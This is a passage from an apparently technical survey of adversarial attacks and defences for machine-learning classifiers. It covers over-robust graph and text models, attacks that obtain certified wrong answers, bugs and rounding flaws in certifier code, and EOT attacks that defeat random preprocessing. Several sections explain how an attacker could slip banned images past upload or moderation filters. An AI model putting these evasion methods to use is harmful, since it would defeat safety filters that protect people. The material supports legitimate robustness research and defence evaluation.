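2. It favoured settings for which each classifier gave its assigned label a high probability, and used them to choose the next 22.
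3. It repeated this for up to 500 rounds.

This needed only the classifiers' probabilities, so an outsider who had access to them could do the same. The team kept 1,008 pictures, three for every combination of classifiers and labels. Ten people chose between the two labels for each picture.

Each classifier matched people only about half the time on the pictures made to target it. Unclear pictures don't explain this, because the four classifiers matched people only 45% to 55% of the time even where all ten people agreed, and the figures were similar when people said they were certain.

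The two classifiers in each pair had to average 50%, but one could have scored much higher than the other. In a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's probabilities, that classifier scored 86% to 88%, but no classifier came close to that with real people's choices.

Among the 17 robust classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures, agreement with people ranged from 61% to 73% and averaged 67.3%. Agreement between people was higher, at 81.3%. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more, so a developer can't use a classifier's robust accuracy ranking as evidence that its boundaries match people's.

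The study has limited bearing on excess tolerance. The four targeted classifiers were trained to keep their answers only within 4/255 of a photograph, and the generated pictures weren't small alterations of photographs. The study also didn't include ordinary classifiers for comparison, so the results don't show whether robust training improved or worsened agreement with people. But someone trying to get a picture past an upload filter can submit any picture, so a region where the filter confidently disagrees with people is useful to them however far it is from the training photographs.

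### Graphs with a known best answer

Excess tolerance is easier to measure if something other than a person can supply the true label. In machine learning, a graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as accounts on a social network joined by friendships. A graph neural network labels a node using its own features and those of its neighbours. An attacker can add or remove edges, usually up to a set number of changes.

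Nobody can look at a graph of a thousand nodes and see whether a few new edges have changed what a node is. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, got around this by generating the graphs themselves:

1. Assign each of 1,000 nodes to one of two classes by the toss of a fair coin.
2. Give each node 21 random feature values drawn from a bell curve centred on its class. A number K sets how far apart the two centres are.
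3. Join each pair of nodes at random, with a probability of 0.63% if they are in the same class and 0.15% if they are not.

Because they knew these rules, they could calculate any new node's most likely class from its features, its edges and the other nodes' labels. No classifier can be right more often than this calculation, which they call g. They treated an edit as a change of meaning if it changed the output of g.

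Same-class edges are 4.2 times as likely as others, so each neighbour multiplies the odds of its own class by 4.2. If a node's features give no information and it has three neighbours in class A and one in class B, the odds are about 18 to 1 in favour of A. Two new edges to class B make the two classes equally likely, and a third makes B the better answer. With informative features, it takes more edges to change the answer.

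The table gives the share of nodes for which g's answer changed after the researchers connected them to nodes of the other class.

| K | Best accuracy from features alone | 1 new edge | 3 new edges | As many new edges as the node had | Two more than that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 11.2% | 53.8% | 60.0% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 68.4% | 9.1% | 46.8% | 55.4% | 99.4% |
| 3.0 | 92.6% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 21.9% | 51.7% |
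| 5.0 | 99.3% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 9.1% |

These budgets are at the low end of what researchers use for graphs. Where the edges matter, a budget of three edges is enough to change the best answer for about half of all nodes. A network that withstands every attack of that size must therefore be wrong about those nodes.

### How much measured robustness is excess

Gosch and colleagues call a network f *over-robust* at a node if f and g agree before the edit, g changes its answer after it, and f does not. This is an invariance example, with g in place of a human judge. To measure how common it is, they compare two averages over the test nodes. R(f) is the number of edge changes that f withstands, divided by the node's number of edges. R(f,g) counts only the changes that leave g's answer as it was. The excess share is

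1 − R(f,g)/R(f).

Suppose f keeps its answer through five changes to a node with five edges, but g switches at the fourth. For that node, R(f) is 5/5 = 1 and R(f,g) is 3/5 = 0.6, so 40% of the measured robustness is excess.

Every graph neural network tested was over-robust when the edges mattered. For a graph convolutional network, a standard design, the excess share was 30.3% at K = 0.5, with a budget equal to the node's number of edges. The edits in this test connected the node to the members of the other class with the most similar features. These edges affect the best answer as much as any other edges to that class, but have little effect on the network's answer.

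The excess share was 11.4% with Nettack, an established attack that searches for edits likely to change the network's answer. The lower figure better indicates how far a conventional robustness score may be inflated. The higher figure is closer to what someone exploiting the tolerance could achieve, because that attacker wants the network's answer to stay the same.

The same networks also made the opposite error, changing their answer after edits that didn't change g's answer. When the researchers corrected for changes of meaning, rankings based on a strong attack stayed the same, but rankings based on a weak attack could change considerably.

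They also found a simple remedy. The networks don't use the known labels of a node's neighbours, although g does. Adding label propagation, which spreads known labels along the edges, to the convolutional network's predictions reduced its excess share from 30.3% to 20.9%. This did not lower accuracy, and it often made the network harder to attack in the usual way. Gosch and colleagues also prove that, for a newly added node in their setting, a classifier can be as accurate as possible and make neither kind of error.

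This is the strongest evidence of excess tolerance at commonly used budgets, but it comes from artificial graphs. The team also tested Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, where they had no g to compare with. Papers with a single link typically kept their predicted label through more than ten changed links. It would be surprising if ten misleading links never mattered, and the team suspects over-robustness, but they couldn't confirm it.

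Whether new edges should change a node's label also depends on the task. A fake account that befriends a hundred honest users is still fake, so a classifier should ignore those friendships. Gosch and colleagues instead consider an attacker who takes over an honest account and uses it for malicious activity. The account's new connections are then real evidence, but an over-robust classifier ignores them.

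### Text that reverses its meaning

In text, a small edit can reverse the true label. *The King is Naked* considers a classifier that decides whether a film review is positive. Adding "not" to "The movie was good" makes the review negative. A moderation filter has the same problem, since deleting "not" from "I will not hurt you" turns it into a threat. "An enjoyable thriller" shares no words with "the movie was good" but has the same label. The number of changed words is therefore a poor guide to the true label, just as ℓ2 distance was for the digit 1, where a shifted copy was further from the original than a 7 was.

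La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, trace part of the problem to the way programs represent words. An embedding turns each word into a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. "Good" and "bad" appear in much the same contexts ("the movie was ..."), so their lists can be close together. Some defences train the classifier to keep its answer when a word's list changes by any amount within a fixed distance ε. If "bad" is within that distance of "good", the classifier learns to ignore the word that decides the label.

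Limiting the changes to real words doesn't solve this, because "bad" is a real word. A developer could remove the obvious mistakes by having people check every permitted substitute. But the classifier would still have no guarantee for paraphrases, and the test would not cover negation.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose a test based on linguistic rules instead of distances. A rule such as negation turns a review into a set of new reviews, each with its own correct label. Let p be the classifier's performance on the original task, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect. The classifier is *semantically robust* to the rule if its average performance on the new reviews is at least p − τ, where τ is a small allowance. With p = 0.80 and τ = 0.05, it must average at least 0.75 on the negated reviews. If a classifier labels "the movie was good" positive and still labels "the movie was not good" positive,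 this test counts the second label as an error, whereas a test of word substitutions would count the unchanged label as a success.

In experiments on film reviews, classifiers that were robust in the usual sense failed on some complex constructions, and training for semantic robustness could improve performance on them. It is clear without a human study that a one-word budget is too large when the word can be "not". The experiments don't show how often deployed text filters keep their answer after such an edit.

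## Experiments on classifiers that issue certificates

A certificate proves that a label is stable, but the label can still be wrong. If a filter returns "allowed" for a picture with a certified radius of 0.5, every picture within that distance of the original would also get through, even if all of them should be banned.

### What a certificate proves about an input

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that a certificate of a given size may belong to a correct or an incorrect label, so its existence does not show whether someone has tampered with the input. Their example is a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same label, with 75% of the votes under noise. At σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every input a certified radius of about 0.34. If there are ten equally common classes, 90% of these certificates belong to wrong labels.

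The theorem doesn't rule out a statistical difference between attacked and untouched images. Attacked images might tend to have smaller radii, because most attacks stop soon after they cross a boundary. Cullen and colleagues accept that a developer could use the radius to rank inputs by risk, but point out that no theory supports this. In their view, only the absence of a certificate is reliable information.

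If a submitted picture has a certified radius of 0.5, an attacker who changed it by less than that can't have changed the filter's answer. The certificate doesn't rule out a small change that altered the picture's true label, or any change of 0.5 or more.

To get a certified wrong answer, an attacker must change the picture by at least r + r′, where r is the certified radius of the original picture and r′ is that of the altered one. The two certified regions can't overlap, because they have different labels and a picture in both would need two labels. This only stops attackers who have to keep their changes small, and someone uploading a picture to a website usually doesn't have to.

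### Large changes that are hard to notice

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, designed an attack for this purpose and called it the Shadow Attack. Ordinary attacks limit the norm of the change δ. The Shadow Attack has no such limit and instead penalises features that would make a change conspicuous:

- C(δ) is large if the change is large on average in any of the three colour channels.
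- TV(δ), the total variation, is large if neighbouring pixels change by different amounts.
- D(δ) is large if red, green and blue change by different amounts, which would alter the picture's colours.

Changes that avoid all three penalties look like soft patches of light or shade, but they can still have a large norm. For example, darkening a whole CIFAR-10 picture by 5% of the brightness range changes it by about 2.8 in ℓ2 norm, more than five times the usual budget of 0.5.

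For a wrong label t, the attack looks for the δ that minimises

(average loss for label t over noisy copies of x + δ) + λc·C(δ) + λtv·TV(δ) + λs·D(δ),

where the λs set the weight of each penalty. The average runs over 400 noisy copies, and it is low only if nearly all of them get the label t. A smoothed classifier gives a large certified radius under the same condition, so the attack pushes the image deep into the wrong region. The search takes 300 steps, although ten were enough in a trial on CIFAR-10. The attacker repeats it for other wrong labels and keeps the best result.

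In one version of the attack, all three colours change by exactly the same amount. This version succeeded on 98.5% of the images for which the classifier had not abstained. A version that allows slight colour differences succeeded on all of them. Ghiasi and colleagues then compared the certified radii of untouched and attacked images:

| Images | σ | Mean radius, untouched | Mean radius, attacked |
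|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong answers had larger certified radii than the right ones at every noise level. The radii also varied less for attacked images, with a standard deviation of 0.14 at σ = 0.5, compared with 0.23 for untouched images. A filter that rejected images with small radii would therefore mostly reject untouched ones.

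The paper makes the same claim for all the models, but its ImageNet figures don't support it. At σ = 0.5 and 1.0, the attacked images had clearly smaller radii. This may be partly because the team tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels on ImageNet to save computing time. Trying them all could only have found equal or larger radii, but we can't tell how much larger.

Even the ImageNet difference would not make a good detector. At σ = 0.5, the radii in both groups had a standard deviation of about 0.2. If they roughly follow bell curves, a cut-off halfway between the two means would misclassify more than a quarter of each group.

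Ghiasi and colleagues report no test with human judges. Their sample pictures look natural, including a black swan that the classifier labels "hook" after a smooth change. But the changes are large enough that some pictures may have become hard to recognise, and only human judges could establish how many.

Adding adversarial training to smoothing did not remove the problem. It raised the mean certified radius of untouched CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.5 from 0.47 to 0.60, but the mean for attacked images was still higher, at 0.65. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that adversarial training enlarges certificates partly by making the classifier too tolerant.

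The attack also works on certificates from interval bounds. Ghiasi and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks that Zhang and colleagues had trained by the same method as their certified digit classifier. For these networks, the attack searches for an image whose wrong label the bounds can certify. The table gives averages over the eight larger networks:

| ℓ∞ budget | Untouched images with the right label and a certificate | Attacked images with a wrong label and a certificate |
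|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| 8/255 | 28.8% | 32.7% |

The paper's text gives a success rate of only about 15% at 2/255, which doesn't match these figures. If the table is right, the attack produced certified wrong answers slightly more often than the networks gave certified correct answers to ordinary images.

### Regions that contain only wrong answers

An attacker can also use the tools of certification directly. Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, built whole regions of images that a network provably mislabels, as follows:

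1. Attack one image many times, and draw a box around the successful results. The box gives each pixel value a range.
2. Use a bounding method to check whether every image in the box gets the wrong label.
3. If the proof fails, narrow some of the ranges, choosing them so that the box stays as large as possible.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the proof succeeds.

On the largest CIFAR-10 network, a typical box held about 10^573 images and took about two minutes to build. The count is so large mainly because each image has 3,072 numbers. An average of about one and a half possible brightness levels per number is enough to produce it.

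The boxes were still useful against smoothing. Dimitrov and colleagues submitted the middle of each box to a smoothed version of the network. The wrong labels it gave these points had certified radii two to six times as large, on average, as those for inputs from the individual attacks. The team had built the boxes against the unsmoothed network, so an attacker wouldn't need to run an attack on the smoothed one to find such inputs.

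However, they left out images on which an attack needed a change more than a third larger than the certified radius, so the result applies to images that were already fairly easy to attack. The method also depends on bounds that don't yet work for networks of ImageNet size.

### Certificates as a guide to the boundary

The Shadow Attack is designed to produce a large certificate for a wrong answer. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) presented the two-stage Certification Aware Attack in *Et Tu Certifications*. This attack instead uses certificates to find the smallest change that alters the label.

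While the label has not changed, the certificate marks an area that the attack does not need to search. The attack moves in the direction that most quickly reduces the leading label's advantage over the runner-up. Each step is slightly longer than the certified radius, subject to a minimum and maximum length.

Once the label has changed, the certificate around the new point guarantees that any step shorter than the certified radius keeps the wrong label. The attack therefore moves back towards the original image by slightly less than that radius, and repeats this to shrink the change to the image.

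Suppose the attack searches along a line, with the original image at position 0 and steps 5% longer than the certified radius:

1. At 0, the certified radius is 1.0. The label can't change before 1.0, so the attack jumps to 1.05.
2. At 1.05, the label is the same and the certified radius is 0.10. The label can't change before 1.15. A step of 0.105 would be very short, so the attack takes its minimum step, here 0.5, to 1.55.
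3. At 1.55, the label is wrong and the certified radius is 0.30. Everything from 1.25 to 1.85 therefore has the same wrong label.
4. The boundary must lie between 1.15 and 1.25. The attack moves back by 0.285, which is 5% less than the radius, and reaches 1.265 with the wrong label intact.

An attacker who saw only the labels at these three points would know that the boundary lies between 1.05 and 1.55. Three more queries, each halving the gap, would narrow that range at least as much as the certificates did. Certificates therefore save little effort along a single line. They may help more in a space with thousands of dimensions, where the attacker also has to choose a direction and each new direction requires a computationally intensive gradient calculation.

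Cullen and colleagues compared their attack with PGD on smoothed classifiers:

| Images | σ | Certification Aware Attack: success | Median size | PGD: success | Median size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90% | 2.02 | 91% | 2.17 |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 97% | 2.23 | 99% | 2.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% | 0.83 | 92% | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96% | 1.26 | 99% | 1.46 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% | 1.14 | 82% | 2.05 |
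| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52% | 1.43 | 91% | 3.42 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the new attack succeeded almost as often as PGD, and its changes were 7% to 15% smaller. It was also faster, taking about half a second per CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.5, compared with about two seconds for PGD.

The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret. The new attack's median changes were much smaller, but the medians include only successful attacks, and the new attack failed far more often. If it mostly failed on images that need large changes, that alone would lower its medians. Comparing the attacks image by image is fairer. At σ = 0.5, the new attack produced the smallest change of the four attacks in 84% of cases and PGD in 13%. At σ = 1.0, the shares were 63% and 35%, although the paper's text gives 54% instead of 63%. The team also chose PGD's settings for ImageNet using only 50 images, rather than the 500 it aimed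 to use elsewhere, because each run was so slow.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the certificates. The PGD in this comparison moves in steps of fixed length and has no stage that brings the image back towards the original. An attacker could add such a stage using only labels, by repeatedly halving the distance. The team also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with MACER, a method meant to enlarge certified radii. Their radii were about a tenth of those in the main experiments, so the certificates carried little information. The attack still made smaller median changes than PGD, though at σ = 1.0 it succeeded on only 59% of images, compared with PGD's 98%. Comparing the same attack with and without certificates would show how much they contribute.

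### Attackers who see only labels

These attacks on smoothed classifiers assume that the attacker can compute gradients. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, tested smoothing against three attacks that use only labels: HopSkipJump, SurFree and RayS. They attacked 200 ImageNet pictures with up to 2,000 queries.

All three attacks find the boundary by repeated halving, which relies on the classifier giving the same label each time it sees the same input. A smoothed classifier draws fresh noise for each query, so its label near the boundary is partly random. Suppose 55% of all possible noisy copies of an image get the wrong label. If the classifier takes a vote among 11 copies, the wrong label wins about 63% of the time. With 101 copies it wins about 84% of the time, and with 10,000 it wins almost always. Voting among fewer copies therefore makes the boundary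 harder to locate.

Maho and colleagues found that using fewer copies forced all three attacks to make larger changes. RayS was affected least, because it depends less on finding an exact boundary point. Adding more noise didn't help the defender, and it reduced accuracy by 3% at σ = 0.05 and 12% at σ = 0.15. A network retrained on noisy images lost only about 12% at σ = 0.25, but it was no harder to attack. Against RayS, it did worse than an ordinary network without smoothing.

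Large certified radii require the opposite settings, a large σ and many copies. A developer who chooses settings to get impressive certificates may therefore end up with a classifier that is less accurate and easier for outsiders to attack. The developer can resolve the conflict over the number of copies by answering users with a vote over a few copies and computing certificates separately with a vote over many, but the conflict over σ remains.

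The label-only attacks needed changes at least 30 times as large as the certified radius. The true margin may be smaller than that, because the attacks had little information and few queries. Cullen and colleagues tested attacks with access to gradients on ImageNet at σ = 0.5, and the median successful attack needed a change only about 2.3 times the certified radius. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different networks and noise levels.

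Random answers may also protect a classifier only until attackers adapt. The three attacks rely on a fixed boundary, but an attacker could repeat each query several times and keep the most common answer. This would remove much of the randomness but require more queries.

### Whether to withhold certificates

Cullen and colleagues (2024) advise developers to treat certificates and vote shares as highly confidential. Hiding only the certificate isn't enough, because anyone who knows σ and the vote shares can calculate the radius. An attacker may not even need the correct σ, since in some of the team's tests the attack still made smaller changes when it assumed a σ that was 50% too high. They conclude that a certified classifier should return only its label.

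A certificate is even more useful to an attacker who wants an invariance example. The filter's answer is guaranteed to stay the same for any change smaller than the certified radius, so the attacker can concentrate on how the picture looks to people, without sending the filter test versions that might attract attention.

But withholding certificates makes no difference to attackers who have the model, because they can compute the certificates themselves. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), smoothing certificates are meant to withstand an attacker who knows the model's design and parameters and the original input, but not the random noise used for the answer. Secrecy can therefore help only against attackers who don't have the model. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that these attackers may be able to train a substitute model and compute certificates on that. The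 team expects secrecy to make attacks take considerably more effort but left measuring this to future work.

Keeping certificates secret also prevents researchers from finding out how good the certificates are. A certified radius is a lower limit on the margin, and a successful attack gives an upper limit. For the median successful attack on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the upper limit was 56% above the lower one. For example, if an image has a certified radius of 0.50 and the smallest known attack on it has size 0.78, its true margin is between the two, and the developer knows that a better proof could raise the certified radius by at most 0.28.

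Averages over a test set are a poorer guide. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares certificates with attacks on a system for detecting intruders in network traffic. The share of inputs that withstood the attacks was up to 30 percentage points higher than the share with a certificate. The paper attributes this gap to cautious certificates, which were based on only 200 noisy copies of each input.

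That can't be the whole explanation, because the two shares measure different things. The attack figure covers only inputs that the system classified correctly before the attack, while the certified figure counts every mistake and abstention as a failure. The researchers also designed the attacks against a different model and measured them in ℓ∞, while the certificates are in ℓ2. Some of the 30-point gap may therefore come from weak attacks or the different way of counting.

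In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues want only trusted users to see certificates, but they also want certification code to be open so that others can audit it. They point to OpenDP, a public library for privacy protection whose developers check both the code and the proofs behind it. A developer can meet both aims by publishing the code, along with certificates for a public set of test images, and returning only a label for each upload. This doesn't work if the developer also releases the model, since anyone could then compute a certificate for any picture.

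### Faults in certifier code

In the attacks described so far, the certificates on wrong answers are mathematically valid. But a certificate can be false because the program that computed it contains a mistake, and audits of public code have found such mistakes.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three faults in a certifier program that bounds how fast a network's scores can change. For each pair of labels, the program computes a number L such that a change of size ε to the input can alter the difference between their scores by at most εL. If the leading label is ahead by 3 and L is 10, no change smaller than 0.3 can put the other label in front.

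One fault affects inputs for which all the scores are equal. The slightest change to such an input can decide its label, so the true margin is zero, yet the program certified these outputs at any radius. An attacker who knows the network can use gradients to search for an input that makes every score zero. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and clothing-picture networks.

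Another fault makes L far too small when a network contains very small weights. To exploit it, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit network with an accuracy of 98.45%, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next. This left the network's behavior unchanged but shrank the program's value of L. The program then reported that 98.42% of the test digits had the correct label and were safe from any ℓ2 change up to 1.58, but the researchers found successful attacks within that distance for 8,682 of the 10,000 test digits. Someone could use this trick to publish a fragile network that appears extremely robust.

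The remaining fault is that rounding can turn L into exactly zero when the weights are tiny. All three faults are in one program and don't affect the mathematics behind it.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks code against a mathematical description of what it should do. At a radius of 0.3, the replacement certified 95.74% of MNIST test digits, almost the same as the old program's 95.76%. But it handles only simple networks, and the CIFAR-10 network they used classified just 57.7% of images correctly. Computing tight limits for that network took hours, and some rounding problems remain.

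### False certificates from rounding

Proofs of robustness usually assume exact numbers, but computers store only a limited number of digits. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) describes a search for inputs where the resulting rounding errors make a certificate false. If an error makes the computed radius slightly too large, the certified region extends just past the boundary. The attack moves the input straight towards the boundary by the computed radius, then tries many inputs whose values differ only in the last few digits.

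The attack succeeded more than half the time on linear classifiers with random weights, up to 23% of the time on a linear classifier for MNIST, and up to 15% of the time on a neural network. These figures rely on ordinary software to measure the size of the input change, which introduces its own rounding errors. With a rigorous upper limit on the size, the attack still worked, but less often.

Many of these violations are far too small to matter in practice, since a change might be inside the certified radius only in the thirteenth decimal place. Jin and colleagues argue that subtracting a small safety margin from the radius still isn't enough, because the error grows with the number of inputs and calculations. They report that attacks remained possible in some cases even with a margin of 0.1.

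The team also reported attacks on randomized smoothing, but Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, could not reproduce them. They suspect that the reported successes were due to chance, because the attack apparently counted a simple majority among the noisy copies as proof that the label had changed. Suppose 51% of all possible noisy copies get the right label and 49% the wrong one. In a vote among 100 copies, the wrong label wins more than a third of the time, so an attack that tries many similar images will soon produce a wrong result by chance. The objection doesn't apply to the linear classifiers or the neural network, since their answers aren't random.

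Voráček and Hein found another way to get false smoothing certificates. When a computer adds noise to a number and rounds the result, the last digits can reveal the original number. They built a classifier for single numbers that checks whether a noisy input could have come from 210/255, or about 0.82. Near 0.82, almost every noisy copy passed this check, so the smoothed classifier returned label 1 with a certified radius of 1.26. At 0, only 46% of copies passed, so it returned label 0, even though 0 is well within that radius.

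The same trick works on images. Voráček and Hein took 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, sorted into two broad classes, and built a classifier with 100% certified accuracy on them at an ℓ2 radius of 3. Yet each picture had a version within a distance of 1 that the classifier labelled differently. A dishonest company could add this classifier to an ordinary network and use it only for pictures in a known test set, leaving all others to the network. An auditor who tested the system on that set would see excellent certificates.

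Such failures seem to require a classifier built for the purpose. Voráček and Hein also wrote a corrected procedure, which rounds the noisy images to whole brightness levels and draws the noise from exactly calculated probabilities. On ordinary networks, its certificates were almost the same as the standard ones. For one CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.5, both procedures certified 50.2% of images at a radius of 0.5. The corrected procedure took 9.87 seconds per image when it reused the same noise for every image, compared with 9.82 for the standard one. For the single-number example, it certified a radius of 0.6, which no longer reaches 0.

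## Experiments with attacks that survive random variation

Unlike randomized smoothing, many simpler defences have no certificate. They crop, resize, blur or compress each upload before classifying it, to try to ruin the attack while leaving the picture recognisable. Whether the attack survives depends mostly on whether the attacker planned for those alterations.

### Attacking the average

In an early demonstration, OpenAI altered a photograph of a tabby cat so that a network labelled it "desktop computer". Enlarging the altered picture by just 0.2% restored the correct label, because OpenAI had searched only for a change that worked at one exact size. OpenAI then attacked many randomly rescaled versions of the picture at once, which produced one that kept its wrong label at every size tested. Adding rotations, shifts and noise to the search produced a picture that kept its wrong label under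 those changes too.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call this method expectation over transformation, or EOT. Let x be the original picture and T the set of alterations t that the classifier's input may undergo, each with its own probability. The attacker looks for the picture x′ that maximises

the average, over random t from T, of log P(target | t(x′)) − λ·d(t(x′), t(x)).

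P(target | t(x′)) is the probability the classifier gives to the attacker's chosen label after the alteration. The distance d measures how different the two pictures look after both have gone through t, and λ sets the penalty for that difference. At each step, the program draws a few alterations, computes the gradient for each, and adjusts the picture in the direction of the average gradient.

Suppose an upload filter has two labels and four ways of cropping a picture. An attacker has two perturbations of equal size for the same banned picture. The attacker found A by attacking crop 1 alone and B by attacking all four crops together. The table gives the probability of "allowed":

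| Crop | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Average probability | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Average of the logarithms | −1.11 | −0.46 |

A fails on two of the four crops and B on only one. If the filter averages its probabilities over the crops, it stops A but lets B through. EOT ranks B above A because the logarithm heavily penalises low probabilities such as A's 0.10.

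If the filter instead picks one crop at random for each upload, A gets through half the time. An attacker who can submit it three times has a seven in eight chance of success. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reports that fixed versions of random defences were no less robust than the originals. In the defences studied, the protection came from effects of the processing other than randomness.

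### Early defences that failed

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues tested EOT on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each under 1,000 random combinations of resizing, rotation, shifting, noise and changed brightness. On average, the network gave the attacker's label 96.4% of the time and the correct label 0.9% of the time. They also printed a toy turtle with an altered surface pattern. In 100 photographs from various angles, the network classified it as a rifle 82 times and as a turtle twice. The attack was less successful with a printed baseball, which the network classified as "espresso" in 59 photographs and correctly in ten.

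An attack that must survive a wider range of alterations generally requires a larger perturbation. A defence that varies its input can therefore help somewhat against an attacker who has to keep changes small.

Developers of defences that randomly alter the input often tested them only against attacks that did not account for the alterations. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) studied networks that label every pixel of a picture. Random alterations appeared to protect these networks, but the benefit disappeared when the attack averaged its gradient over ten samples of the alterations.

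*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found the same problem in defences from a leading machine learning conference. One defence resized each picture at random and added a border of random width. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and thought it computationally impossible to search many more of the possible combinations. There are about 12,500 combinations, but EOT needs only a small sample at each step. EOT reduced the accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong all ten times it was tested.

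Compression is hard to attack for a different reason, which is that it rounds numbers. If a program rounds 0.63 to 0.6, a tiny change to the input usually leaves the output at 0.6, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran the real compression to get the classifier's answer, but computed the gradient as if compression had left the picture unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step but accurate enough over many steps. Using this approximation with EOT, they defeated five defences that included cropping and JPEG compression. The strongest had kept over 60% accuracy in its developers' tests, but fell to 0% under this attack.

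These defences never had the robustness that their developers reported. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list several signs of a weak test, such as an attack without gradients beating one with full access to the network, or an attack with no size limit sometimes failing. One defence, which combined adversarial training with converting pixel values into coarse steps, scored 80% against its developers' white-box attack but only 67% against images made for another network. Its true score was 30% or less. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues passed the checks, so its modest robust accuracy reflects a real limit of the defence.

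Some random defences fail even without EOT. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found that most random defences don't vary the input enough to withstand ordinary PGD. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) found some benefit against attackers who knew only part of the system, but attacks adapted to the defences defeated all three it tested.

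### Which adversarial images are stable

A January 2026 study, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, helps explain why ordinary PGD can produce images that survive random variation. Its CIFAR-10 network had been trained on pictures with random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. Ordinary attack images mostly kept their wrong label under those same changes, even though the attack had not used them.

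The study distinguishes two kinds of adversarial image. Some contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that do help predict the wrong class in the training data. Others exploit an accident of one network's decision boundary. Training on altered images encourages a network to rely on patterns that survive the alterations, so an attacker who adds such a pattern gets a wrong label that is about as stable as a correct one.

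To isolate the second kind, the researchers trained four more copies of the network from different random starting points. They changed the attack to push the target network towards the wrong label while keeping the other four on the right one.

| Attack | Wrong label before alteration | Wrong label after | Correct label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 100% | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| PGD that spares the other copies | 98.1% | 3.9% | 85.7% |

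So about 86% of the second group return to the correct label, but the researchers deliberately made these images fail on other networks, which an attacker has no reason to do.

Ordinary attacks produce similar images when the budget is very small. At 1/255, 64% of successful attacks on an ordinary network had little effect on the other copies. The share fell to 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at the usual budget of 8/255. On an adversarially trained network, it was 37% at 8/255 and 3.5% at 32/255. Random alterations may therefore add some protection to a network that is already robust. This is an inference, because these shares measure the effect on other networks, and the study measured stability under alteration only at 16/255.

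The researchers also looked at how the loss changes in random directions around each image. It rises steeply around the fragile images, but around the stable ones it behaves much as it does around untouched photographs. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for the worst small change to a network's parameters instead of its input, protected specifically against the fragile attacks. It raised accuracy under attack at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%, but at 8/255, the usual attack budget, accuracy stayed below 1%. The average ℓ2 change needed to insert a misleading pattern was 0.38 with or without the method, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

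### Treating instability as a sign of attack

Some detectors compare an upload with altered copies of it and flag it if the classifier's response changes a lot. This can catch the attacked cat image that the classifier labels as a cat again when it is enlarged. It would miss most of the ordinary attack images in the January study, just as a cut-off on certified radii would miss attacked images with large radii.

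Recent measurements look more encouraging. Sawai and Zhou (2026), in *GapAttack*, attacked ImageBind, a network that produces embeddings of pictures and sound as well as text. Other programs use these embeddings to classify or describe the picture. The attacks changed each picture until its embedding resembled that of a chosen text. Sawai and Zhou then altered 100 pictures in six ways and measured how similar the embeddings stayed, where 1 means that they point in the same direction:

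| Alteration | Untouched | GapAttack | Simpler attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Blur | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Rotation, shift and shear | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Colour change | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Mirror image | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Changed perspective | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Average | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

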